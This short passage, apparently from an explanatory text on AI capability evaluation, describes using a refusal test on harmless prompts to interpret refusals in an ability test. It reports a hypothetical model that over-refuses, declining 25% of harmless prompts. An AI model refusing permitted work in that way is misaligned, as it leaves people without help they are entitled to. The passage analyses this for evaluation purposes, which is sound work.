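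When the conditions do match, the refusal test helps explain the refusals in the ability test. If a model refuses 20% of an ability test but answers 99% of similar harmless prompts, the ability test probably contains material that the developer meant to restrict. If the model also refuses 25% of the harmless prompts, many of its refusals in the ability test are probably over-refusals, and the developer may be able to remove them without making the model more dangerous.
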